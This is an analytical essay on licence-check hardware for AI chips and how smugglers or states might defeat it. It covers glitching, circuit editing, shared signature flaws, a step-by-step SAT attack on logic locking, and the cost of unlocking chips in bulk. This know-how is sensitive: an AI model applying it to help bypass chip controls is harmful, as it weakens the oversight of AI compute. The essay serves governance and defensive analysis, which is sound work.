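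Ansari (2026) thinks 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors and side-channel protection (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Side-channel protection matters less for Petrie's main design, because the block holds only a public key and has no secret to leak. Even if each block were four times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up 2% of the chip and 1,000 would take up 0.2%, so size alone is unlikely to rule the idea out.

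### What redundancy buys

Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of defeating any one block, the attempts are independent, and a single failure ruins the chip. The chance of defeating 1,000 blocks is

0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.00004

The attacker would ruin about 23,000 chips for each one unlocked. With 100 blocks, the chance would be 37%.

Circuit editing with an ion beam fits these assumptions fairly well, since a slip can destroy the chip. If each edit took an hour (an invented figure), 1,000 blocks would take six weeks of machine time. At the few hundred dollars an hour that Kömmerling and Kuhn reported in 1999, this would cost several hundred thousand dollars per chip. A $1 billion project that wanted 10,000 chips could spend only $100,000 on each, including the price of the chip.

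Glitching is different because a failed attempt usually does no harm. If each try takes a second and has a 1% chance of success, the attacker needs 100 seconds per block on average, or about 28 hours for 1,000 blocks. The work grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. If each success gives 12 hours of use, the first blocks will stop again before the attacker reaches the last. But a glitch that wrote a huge number into the allowance would avoid that problem, and one voltage dip might affect many blocks at once. Petrie suggests several counters per block, randomly timed checks, and detectors that reset the allowance when they sense a glitch.

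Petrie's paper is inconsistent about how many blocks the attacker has to defeat. According to the introduction, the attacker must defeat every block, but a later passage puts the requirement at only a majority. The difference matters a lot, as the next table shows for an attacker who still has a 99% chance of defeating each block.

| Blocks that can stay locked, out of 1,000 | Chance of a usable chip |
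|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | More than 99% |

How many blocks an attacker can leave locked depends on what the blocks control. Suppose a chip has 125 computing cores with eight blocks each, and a locked block stops only its own core. The attacker would unlock all eight blocks in 92% of the cores, or about 115, and could run the chip on those. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that disabling cores slows nearly every program. A slower chip would still be useful to the attacker, though, so the blocks would protect the chip better on routes that all the cores share.

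That placement also makes accidental failures more serious. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing in the locked position, and any failure stops the chip, then a chip with 10,000 blocks has a 1% chance of stopping each year. A cluster of 16,000 chips would lose about 160 a year. Chip makers normally deal with manufacturing defects by disabling the faulty cores and selling the rest of the chip. They could design the blocks with similar tolerance, but if a chip can work with 20 dead blocks, an attacker can leave 20 locked and still use it.

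### Attacks that open every lock at once

Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Let *c* be the chance that the attacker finds one method that works on every block. The total chance of success is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.00004

If *c* is 1%, the total is just over 1%, and adding another 9,000 blocks would hardly change it. Engineers call this kind of problem a *common-cause failure*.

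A mistake in the signature check would be present in every copy of the block. In 2022 Neil Madden found that recent versions of Java accepted an ECDSA signature of two zeros as valid for any message. Petrie chose the same signature scheme. Java's developers could fix the flaw with an update, which isn't possible for a permanent circuit.

The random number generators could also fail together, since they share a power supply. In 2009 Theodore Markettos and Simon Moore fed a steady signal into the supply of a secure microcontroller that used irregular loops like Petrie's. The loops synchronised with the signal, which cut the number of likely outputs from 2<sup>64</sup> to about 3,300. If a security block had only 3,300 likely challenges, its owner could collect licences for them and reuse those licences. Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness.

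An attacker might also find a route through the chip that no block controls and rewrite the workload to use only that route. Petrie suggests auditing the layout and making sure several blocks control every route. Someone at the design company or factory could create an uncontrolled route deliberately. Ansari considers such sabotage a more serious threat from states than editing chips one by one, because it affects a whole production run. Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips, although Dorschel and colleagues found that some malicious changes do not show up in such images.

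The main defence against a shared flaw is to use several kinds of block. Petrie suggests different physical layouts and different signature schemes, some of them resistant to quantum computers. Other blocks would use AES with their own secret keys, or a counter in place of random numbers. The counters have a shared weakness too. Each one records a licence by writing an antifuse, which requires a high-voltage source that several blocks would probably share. If an attacker disabled that source, the counters would stop and old licences would work again. A block could prevent this by checking that the antifuse had changed before granting any allowance.

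Suppose 1,000 blocks are divided equally among four designs, and the attacker finds a flaw that unlocks every block of one design. The other 750 blocks would still limit the attacker's chance of success to 0.05%, as long as their designs do not share the flaw.

Separate designs often share flaws. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence system from the same specification. They ran each program on a million tests. Six programs never failed, and the others passed more than 99% of the tests. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 if the failures had been independent. On some tests, eight programs failed.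 Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

AI coding agents seem to have the same problem. According to Shape of Code, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with agents from five companies. In each of three programming languages, about 425 tests caused more than one program to fail, compared with the 6 to 57 expected if the programs failed independently.

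Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. A chip maker could use different teams and algorithms to reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but could not show by testing that the attacker's chance of success was really 0.00004.

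### A block without cryptography

Petrie also describes a block that would still work if every cipher and signature scheme failed. At the factory, the manufacturer writes 10,000 random bits into the block's antifuses and gives the authority a copy. Each challenge specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence contains the bits stored there.

The owner can learn up to 50 bits of the secret from each licence. Petrie assumes monthly licences and allows for about 100 in five years, including some for restarts, so the owner could learn 5,000 bits, half of the secret. The owner would then know 25 of the 50 bits in a typical challenge and have to guess the other 25, which have 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possible combinations. If the block accepts one guess a second, trying them all takes a little over a year.

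That estimate assumes the challenge stays the same after a wrong guess. If the block issues a new one each time, the owner will sometimes get a challenge with more than 25 familiar bits. The owner then has a 3/4 chance of getting any one bit right and needs an average of (4/3)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1.8 million, guesses. That takes only 20 days, or 41 if producing each challenge takes another second. Storing 20,000 bits instead of 10,000 would raise the average to about 500 years, if the authority stopped after 100 licences.

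An attacker could also try to read the antifuses, as IOActive did on the RP2350. Petrie would give every block a different secret, so reading one secret would not unlock the other blocks.

### Theft or loss of the licensing key

Extra blocks give no protection against a thief who has the authority's private key. Petrie's earlier firmware scheme allowed recovery from such a theft by installing a new public key, but here the public key is built into the silicon. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. This would limit the damage, but a manufacturer would probably have to change at least one of the expensive masks that print the circuit for each new key.

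Losing the key could be even worse for the owners. If every copy disappeared, the chips would stop permanently once they used up their allowances. For a million chips at $30,000 each, that would be a loss of $30 billion. The authority can keep encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

As in the firmware scheme, Petrie would divide the power to sign among several parties. As an invented example, suppose five parties each hold a key, and each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost.

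| Holders who must approve | Thieves get enough keys | Too few keys survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A three-of-five requirement protects reasonably well against both dangers. But if all five bought the same model of secure storage, one flaw in it could expose every key.

The keys would also be in constant use. On Petrie's assumptions of a million chips, 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day, the authority would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second. Computers can sign that fast, but the keys could not stay locked in a vault. One signature could cover a whole chip if the authority signed a list of the blocks' challenges and each block could confirm that its own was on the list, though this would require more circuitry.

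Each request would contain about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip. Petrie notes that this may worry operators of isolated data centres, because someone could smuggle out secrets disguised as random numbers.

### Prototypes

Nobody appears to have published results from a working chip with Petrie's blocks, or measured how they would affect an accelerator's speed or manufacturing yield. A block on a data path adds delay, so Petrie would put the blocks where the delay wouldn't slow the chip. Ansari classifies embedded off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype.

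Researchers have built simpler, related designs. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, designed an off-switch for two small GPUs and verified it in the code that describes their circuits. It recognised genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. However, it is a single module with a stored secret key, and it turns the chip off only when it receives a command, which an owner could block.

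In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) tested a gate on a real reprogrammable chip running a language model. The gate holds back each job until it has checked that a separate authority approved the job and that nobody has used the approval before. In the test, it let through all 21,000 approved jobs, blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated ones, and added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. The threat model excludes physical attacks and glitching and assumes that attackers cannot reset the gate, whereas Petrie's blocks would have to withstand all three.

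A strong check can also fail at its connection to the circuit it controls. Researchers have long worked on *logic locking*, which makes a chip give wrong answers without a secret key. Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, call it a "cat-and-mouse game" and describe how they defeated a lock based on AES without breaking AES itself, by separating it from the rest of the recovered design. Petrie would place the security transistors right next to the ones they control, so that cutting the connection risks damaging both.

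### Refusing a licence

Nvidia objects that an off-switch would give hackers a way in. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) bases this partly on the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for investigators. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the access feature and still use the encryption, because the feature relied on a check value of only 16 bits.

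Petrie's design avoids part of Nvidia's objection. A hacker who stole the licensing key could unlock chips but could not turn any off, because a chip stops only when licences fail to arrive. Someone who wanted to disable chips would have to destroy the keys, cut off the licensing office or persuade it to refuse licences. Licences that last several days would give the authority time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device.

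The authority could still abuse its power. A government could withhold licences to win a trade dispute or punish a company it disliked, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving a foreign state that leverage. Dividing the keys among five governments would help, but requiring all five to approve would let any one of them shut down every chip.

Ma and colleagues propose slowing chips down instead of stopping them, so that a mistake would do less harm. In their simulations, cutting the capacity of a shared cache to an eighth slowed one stage of a language model's work by 80%, while most other programs slowed far less. But a smuggler could make up for the slowdown by using more chips, since five chips at a fifth of their normal speed do roughly the work of one at full speed.

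## Unlocking chips in volume and building chips without the lock

A smuggler who wants thousands of restricted chips has to consider the total cost of unlocking them. A method that takes years of research may still be cheap per chip if it works on every one, but even an easy method may be expensive if it ruins half the chips. The smuggler can also avoid the lock by having chips made without it or finding chips that never had it.

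### What each unlocked chip costs

Suppose an attacker spends *F* on research and then *c* on the work for each chip. A share *y* of the chips survives the work, and each ruined chip was worth *V*. To end up with *n* working chips, the attacker has to start with *n*/*y* of them, so the total cost is

*F* + (*n*/*y*)(*c* + (1 − *y*)*V*)

*V* counts only for ruined chips, because the attacker keeps the others.

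Suppose the research costs $50 million (*F*), the work costs $2,000 per chip (*c*), 90% of the chips survive it (*y*) and each ruined chip costs $30,000 (*V*). These figures are all invented. An attacker who wants 10,000 working chips starts with 11,111 and ruins 1,111. The research costs $50 million, the work $22 million and the ruined chips $33 million, which comes to about $10,600 per working chip. An attacker who wants only 100 pays about $506,000 each.

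A pure software break needs almost no work on each chip and ruins none, so the second term disappears and the cost per chip is *F*/*n*. The table assumes that research costs $50 million for either kind of break.

| Working chips | Cost per chip, physical break | Cost per chip, software break |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $505,556 | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | $55,556 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,556 | $5,000 |
| 100,000 | $6,056 | $500 |
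| 1,000,000 | $5,606 | $50 |

For 100 chips, the kind of break hardly matters. For a million, the physical break costs more than 100 times as much per chip.

Making the research harder mostly affects small buyers. Another $50 million of research would add $500,000 to the cost of each chip for someone who wants 100, but only $500 for someone who wants 100,000. Large buyers have more to fear from a lock that ruins chips when they attack it:

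| Chips that survive | Cost per working chip, not counting research |
|---|---|
| 99% | $2,323 |
| 90% | $5,556 |
| 50% | $34,000 |
| 10% | $290,000 |

At a 50% success rate, unlocking a chip costs more than the chip is worth. Petrie's design with 1,000 security blocks would raise that cost to about $740 million if the attacker had to defeat every block separately, with a 99% chance of success on each.

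The formula leaves out time and equipment. Petrie and Aarne list both, along with the success rate and cost of each modification, as factors that decide whether a hardware attack can scale. Delay matters because a chip modified after two years has already lost more than half of its useful life at the frontier.

### Workshops that handle GPUs in volume

China already has an industry that repairs restricted GPUs. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, describes about a dozen firms that repair Nvidia's H100 and A100, which the United States barred from sale to China in 2022. Nvidia cannot legally service these chips there, and some had run around the clock for years. One firm repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month.

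The larger firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, so the example's assumed $2,000 is about the price of an ordinary repair. At 500 chips a month, the firm would take 22 months to process the example's 11,111 chips. A dozen firms of that size would take less than two months.

Other workshops turn gaming cards into AI hardware. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes a production line that converts Nvidia's top gaming card. Robotic arms take the GPU and memory chips off the original board. Machines then place the chips on a slimmer board that fits a server, solder them and inspect the result. Factories had earlier done this with the previous model, which arrived by the pallet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*.

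The number of cards converted is uncertain. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarises an October report of thousands of cards a day, but this estimate rests on leaked video. Prices suggest strong demand. The card cost $1,999 at launch, and by September 2026 the cheapest American listings had passed $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). Custom versions started at $8,500, according to the October summary, which also mentions that Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the card. That would raise prices regardless of what the workshops were doing.

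All of this is work on circuit boards. The repair firms replace fans and broken parts and diagnose faults in boards and memory. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found independent shops that salvage chips from dead boards. None of these reports describes anyone bypassing secure boot or changing a circuit inside a GPU. A GPU keeps its fuses, keys and boot ROM when it moves to a new board, so a licence check built into the GPU would move with it.

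A licensing component elsewhere on the old board would stay behind. This is a serious weakness of locks that manufacturers add to existing products, unless the GPU cannot run without the added part. The workshops could also install glitching attachments like those that repair shops soldered into the Xbox 360. Someone with a laboratory would have to develop the attachment first, so the workshops lower *c* but not *F*.

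### Surplus, fake and copied chips

Most chip designers do not own a factory, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer such as TSMC. The manufacturer could in principle make more chips than the designer ordered and sell the extras. Engineers call this *overproduction*.

Surplus copies of a locked chip would also have the lock, because it is part of the pattern the factory prints. A regulator with a register of chips would have no record of the surplus copies and would not issue licences for them. Overproduction would therefore help a smuggler only if the factory also removed the lock from the pattern or somebody leaked a key.

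Some counterfeits do not work at all. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) describes a card whose GPU was a piece of plastic stamped with a production date in 2030. Cards like this cheat their buyers but add no computing power.

A thief who steals the design files is in a much stronger position, because the thief can delete the licence check before making any chips. Petrie's thousands of security blocks would slow this work down, but a mistake in a file would not ruin any chips. The thief could find the blocks one by one, reconnect the circuits each one controlled and test the result in simulation as often as necessary.

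### Locking a design against its own factory

Logic locking is meant to make both surplus chips and stolen designs useless. In 2008 Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov proposed an early version called EPIC. The designer adds extra gates to the circuit, each controlled by one bit of a secret key. A gate passes its signal on unchanged if its bit is right and flips the signal if the bit is wrong. The factory never sees the key. The designer loads it into each finished chip, so any chips the factory makes for itself give wrong answers.

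In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed how to find the key, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms*. The attacker needs the locked design, which a dishonest factory already has, and one working chip, which anyone can buy. The attack relies on a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. It works as follows:

1. The solver finds an input for which at least two possible keys would give different outputs.
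2. The attacker feeds that input to the working chip and records the output.
3. The solver rules out every key that would have given a different output.
4. The attacker repeats these steps until no input can distinguish the remaining keys. Any of them will then unlock the design.

A simple example is a circuit with two inputs that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The designer locks it with two key bits, one for each input. A key bit flips its input if the key bit is 1, so the correct key is 00.

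| Key | Output for 00 | Output for 01 | Output for 10 | Output for 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker tries the input 11, the working chip outputs 1, which rules out all three wrong keys. The input 00 is less helpful because it rules out only one. In most real circuits, the solver found plenty of helpful inputs. Subramanyan and colleagues tested 441 circuits locked by six published methods and recovered the key for 418 of them.

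Designers responded in 2016 with locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, which make every input about as unhelpful to an attacker as 00 in the example. Ruling out 128-bit keys one at a time would take too long to be practical. But because each input rules out so few keys, a chip with a wrong key gives the right answer almost all the time, and a pirate might still sell it. The new locks were also separate from the rest of the circuit, so attackers could find and remove them.

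The next idea was to damage the original circuit slightly and have the lock repair it, so that removing the lock would leave a faulty chip. A laboratory at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus used this method, called SFLL, to lock part of an ARM processor, and had GlobalFoundries manufacture the chip in Singapore. NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* (2017) says that these chips "can't be reverse engineered". The laboratory published everything about the chip except the key and invited people to attack it.

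Two years later, Deepak Sirone and Subramanyan published an attack on a version of SFLL. It defeated 65 of 80 test circuits, about 90% of them without a working chip. The test circuits did not include the Abu Dhabi processor, but the result undermined the method. Researchers were still designing and breaking locks in 2026, when Aksoy and colleagues defeated one based on AES.

An AI chip might be harder to attack than these test circuits because it consists largely of multipliers, which are difficult for SAT solvers to analyze. The attacker also has to set and read values deep inside the working chip, usually through test connections that the designer can disable.

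However, every chip the designer sells contains the same key, because the key has to complete the same circuit in each. Someone who reads it from one chip, for example by probing, can activate any number of surplus chips. Logic locking also doesn't restrain a chip's owner, because the key is already loaded. It could protect the supply chain, but a regulator would still need a separate licence check.

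### Why a stolen design needs a leading factory

Anyone with a stolen, unlocked design still has to get the chip made. The finest patterns on today's AI chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Ansari notes that in 2023 TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only companies making chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation.

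A layout is also specific to one factory's process, because it fixes the exact shape of every transistor and wire. A factory with older equipment would have to redraw it. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres, and a standard lithography machine can print at most 858 in one exposure. If the older process hypothetically fitted half as many transistors into the same area, the chip would need 1,628 square millimetres. The thief would have to divide it into two pieces and design a fast connection between them. The resulting chip would use more power and still need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts.

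In the cost formula, copying a design keeps *c* and the losses small but makes *F* very large. If a suitable factory cost $20 billion, it would add $20,000 to the cost of each chip over the first million chips, or $2,000 over ten million. A large state could afford that, but nobody may sell it the EUV machines.

Deceiving an existing chipmaker is cheaper. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, although American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these components for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. Huawei had designed the chip itself, so it did not need to steal a design or break a lock.

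China can also make accelerators in its own factories, and these would have no American lock either. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had produced at most roughly a million *H100-equivalents* by the end of 2025, less than 5% of the world's total. This unit measures a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic against an H100's. Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations of smuggling, and put this at roughly a quarter of what China had imported legally or produced itself. That total was therefore about 1.2 million, including about 220,000 from Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. China probably produced much less than the remaining million, because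 it had legally imported other chips too.

Experts disagree about how fast this is changing. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in crucial equipment and another that its chips are approaching recent Western ones. Ansari also describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's industry. A very strong lock could have the same effect by making foreign chips less useful to Chinese buyers.

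### Buying chips that never had a lock

For now, buying smuggled chips is simpler for a buyer in China than unlocking chips or building them without the lock. Smuggled chips work on arrival because no regulator has yet required a licence check in AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The range is so wide because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them:

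- From indictments and news investigations, it listed cases in which chips had left legal channels. It then allowed for false allegations and for cases that nobody had discovered. This gave a median of 530,000.
- From journalists' reports on the Chinese market, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. This gave a median of 700,000.

The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is a little less reassuring than it would be if they were fully independent. The first method depends heavily on what share of smuggling has been uncovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, but it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

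Trade continued in 2026 at much higher prices. In June, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. In November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that servers with the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, were on sale for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. Thousands of these chips came up for sale after the United States tightened its rules on remote access, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). One vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

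Once some chips have locks, a smuggler can either unlock those or pay extra for chips without one. If an unlocked chip costs *g* more than a locked one, the physical break in the example becomes the cheaper choice when

*n* > *F* / (*g* − $5,556)

Epoch AI puts typical resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The next table applies those markups, and the fivefold one from November 2026, to a $30,000 chip.

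| Price of an unlocked chip | Extra cost (*g*) | Chips needed before unlocking is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $15,000 | About 5,300 |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | About 2,050 |
| $150,000 | $120,000 | About 440 |

The real gap would probably be smaller, since part of today's markup pays for smuggling, and locked chips would have to be smuggled too. Even so, the largest alleged operations would be well above these thresholds. Epoch AI attributes about 80,000 chips to a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, and about 50,000 to a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Neither figure has been tested at trial. In the example, a ring with 80,000 locked chips could unlock them for about $6,200 each.

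By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, locked chips could take nearly eight years to displace unlocked ones at the frontier. The price of old A100 servers suggests that buyers who cannot get anything better will keep using unlocked chips even longer. Buyers could also use gaming cards if the rules apply only to data-centre chips. These cards have less memory and slower links to each other, so they are better suited to running models than to training the largest ones.

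### How much security is enough

Researchers disagree about how strong a lock must be to be worth having. Rohlf (2024), a security specialist, argues that a hardware-enabled mechanism "must be near perfect to provide long term value", because adversaries will invest far more in breaking it than anyone invests in jailbreaking an iPhone, and will find whatever flaws it has. Rohlf also wants the attacker's costs to rise with every chip. A mechanism that can be broken through a memory bug shared by all chips fails this test, but one that forces the attacker to extract a different key from each chip might pass.

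Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention to defend their lower standard, that circumvention should not be worthwhile for most actors, but the convention is a poor precedent. They credit it with making secret violations harder through surprise inspections. It never set up an inspection system, and the Soviet Union expanded a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The principle may still be right, but it needs a better example.

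Ansari sets different standards for three groups of adversaries.

| Adversary | Likely attacks | What the protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Modified firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Evasion costs more than compliance |
| Well-funded groups in permissive countries | Power measurements and glitching on selected chips | Evasion costs more than compliance |
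| States | Circuit editing, full reverse engineering, sabotage in the supply chain | Evasion leaves evidence that somebody can find later |

The cost formula supports Rohlf's worry about shared flaws. A $50 million software break used on 100,000 chips costs $500 per chip, which would deter nobody. To deter attackers, the cost of unlocking each additional chip has to be high as well as unavoidable. An attachment that cost $2,000 to install and never ruined a chip would have to be paid for on every chip, but it would still be a bargain on a $30,000 chip.

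The cost needed to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker would give up by obeying the rule. An American cloud company can get a licence for little or nothing. In the example, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost it about $106 million, and a 50% chance of a $1 billion penalty would add an expected $500 million. Even a mediocre lock would probably deter such a company from unlocking chips, as Petrie and Aarne and Ansari expect.

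A smuggler's customer in Shenzhen cannot get a licence, so complying means going without the chip. If unlocked chips cost $15,000 extra, a lock would have to ruin one chip in five to make unlocking more expensive for a buyer of 10,000, and if they cost $120,000 extra, nearly four in five. For this customer, a lock that makes unlocking "more expensive than compliance" would have to be close to the near-perfect lock that Rohlf demands.

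It is less clear whether states could unlock chips in volume. Ansari argues that even a highly capable state could not afford to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. This is convincing for circuit editing, which might cost several hundred thousand dollars per chip, or billions for 10,000 chips, but much less so for a glitching attachment, which would cost about $20 million to install on the same number. Ansari's other safeguard, evidence of tampering, would deter only a state that admits inspectors.

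Rohlf goes further and says there is "no protection at all" unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has the mechanism. Prices in China suggest this claim is too strong. A budget of $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each but fewer than 7,000 at $150,000, so scarcity limits a buyer even when the chips are unlocked.

Unlocked chips limit what a lock can achieve. If a buyer can get an unlocked chip for $15,000 extra, a lock that costs $100,000 to defeat is no better than one that costs $16,000 to defeat. Until the unlocked chips wear out or fall behind newer ones, a government whose lock already costs $16,000 to defeat would gain more by catching smugglers, which raises the price of every chip they sell, than by strengthening the lock.
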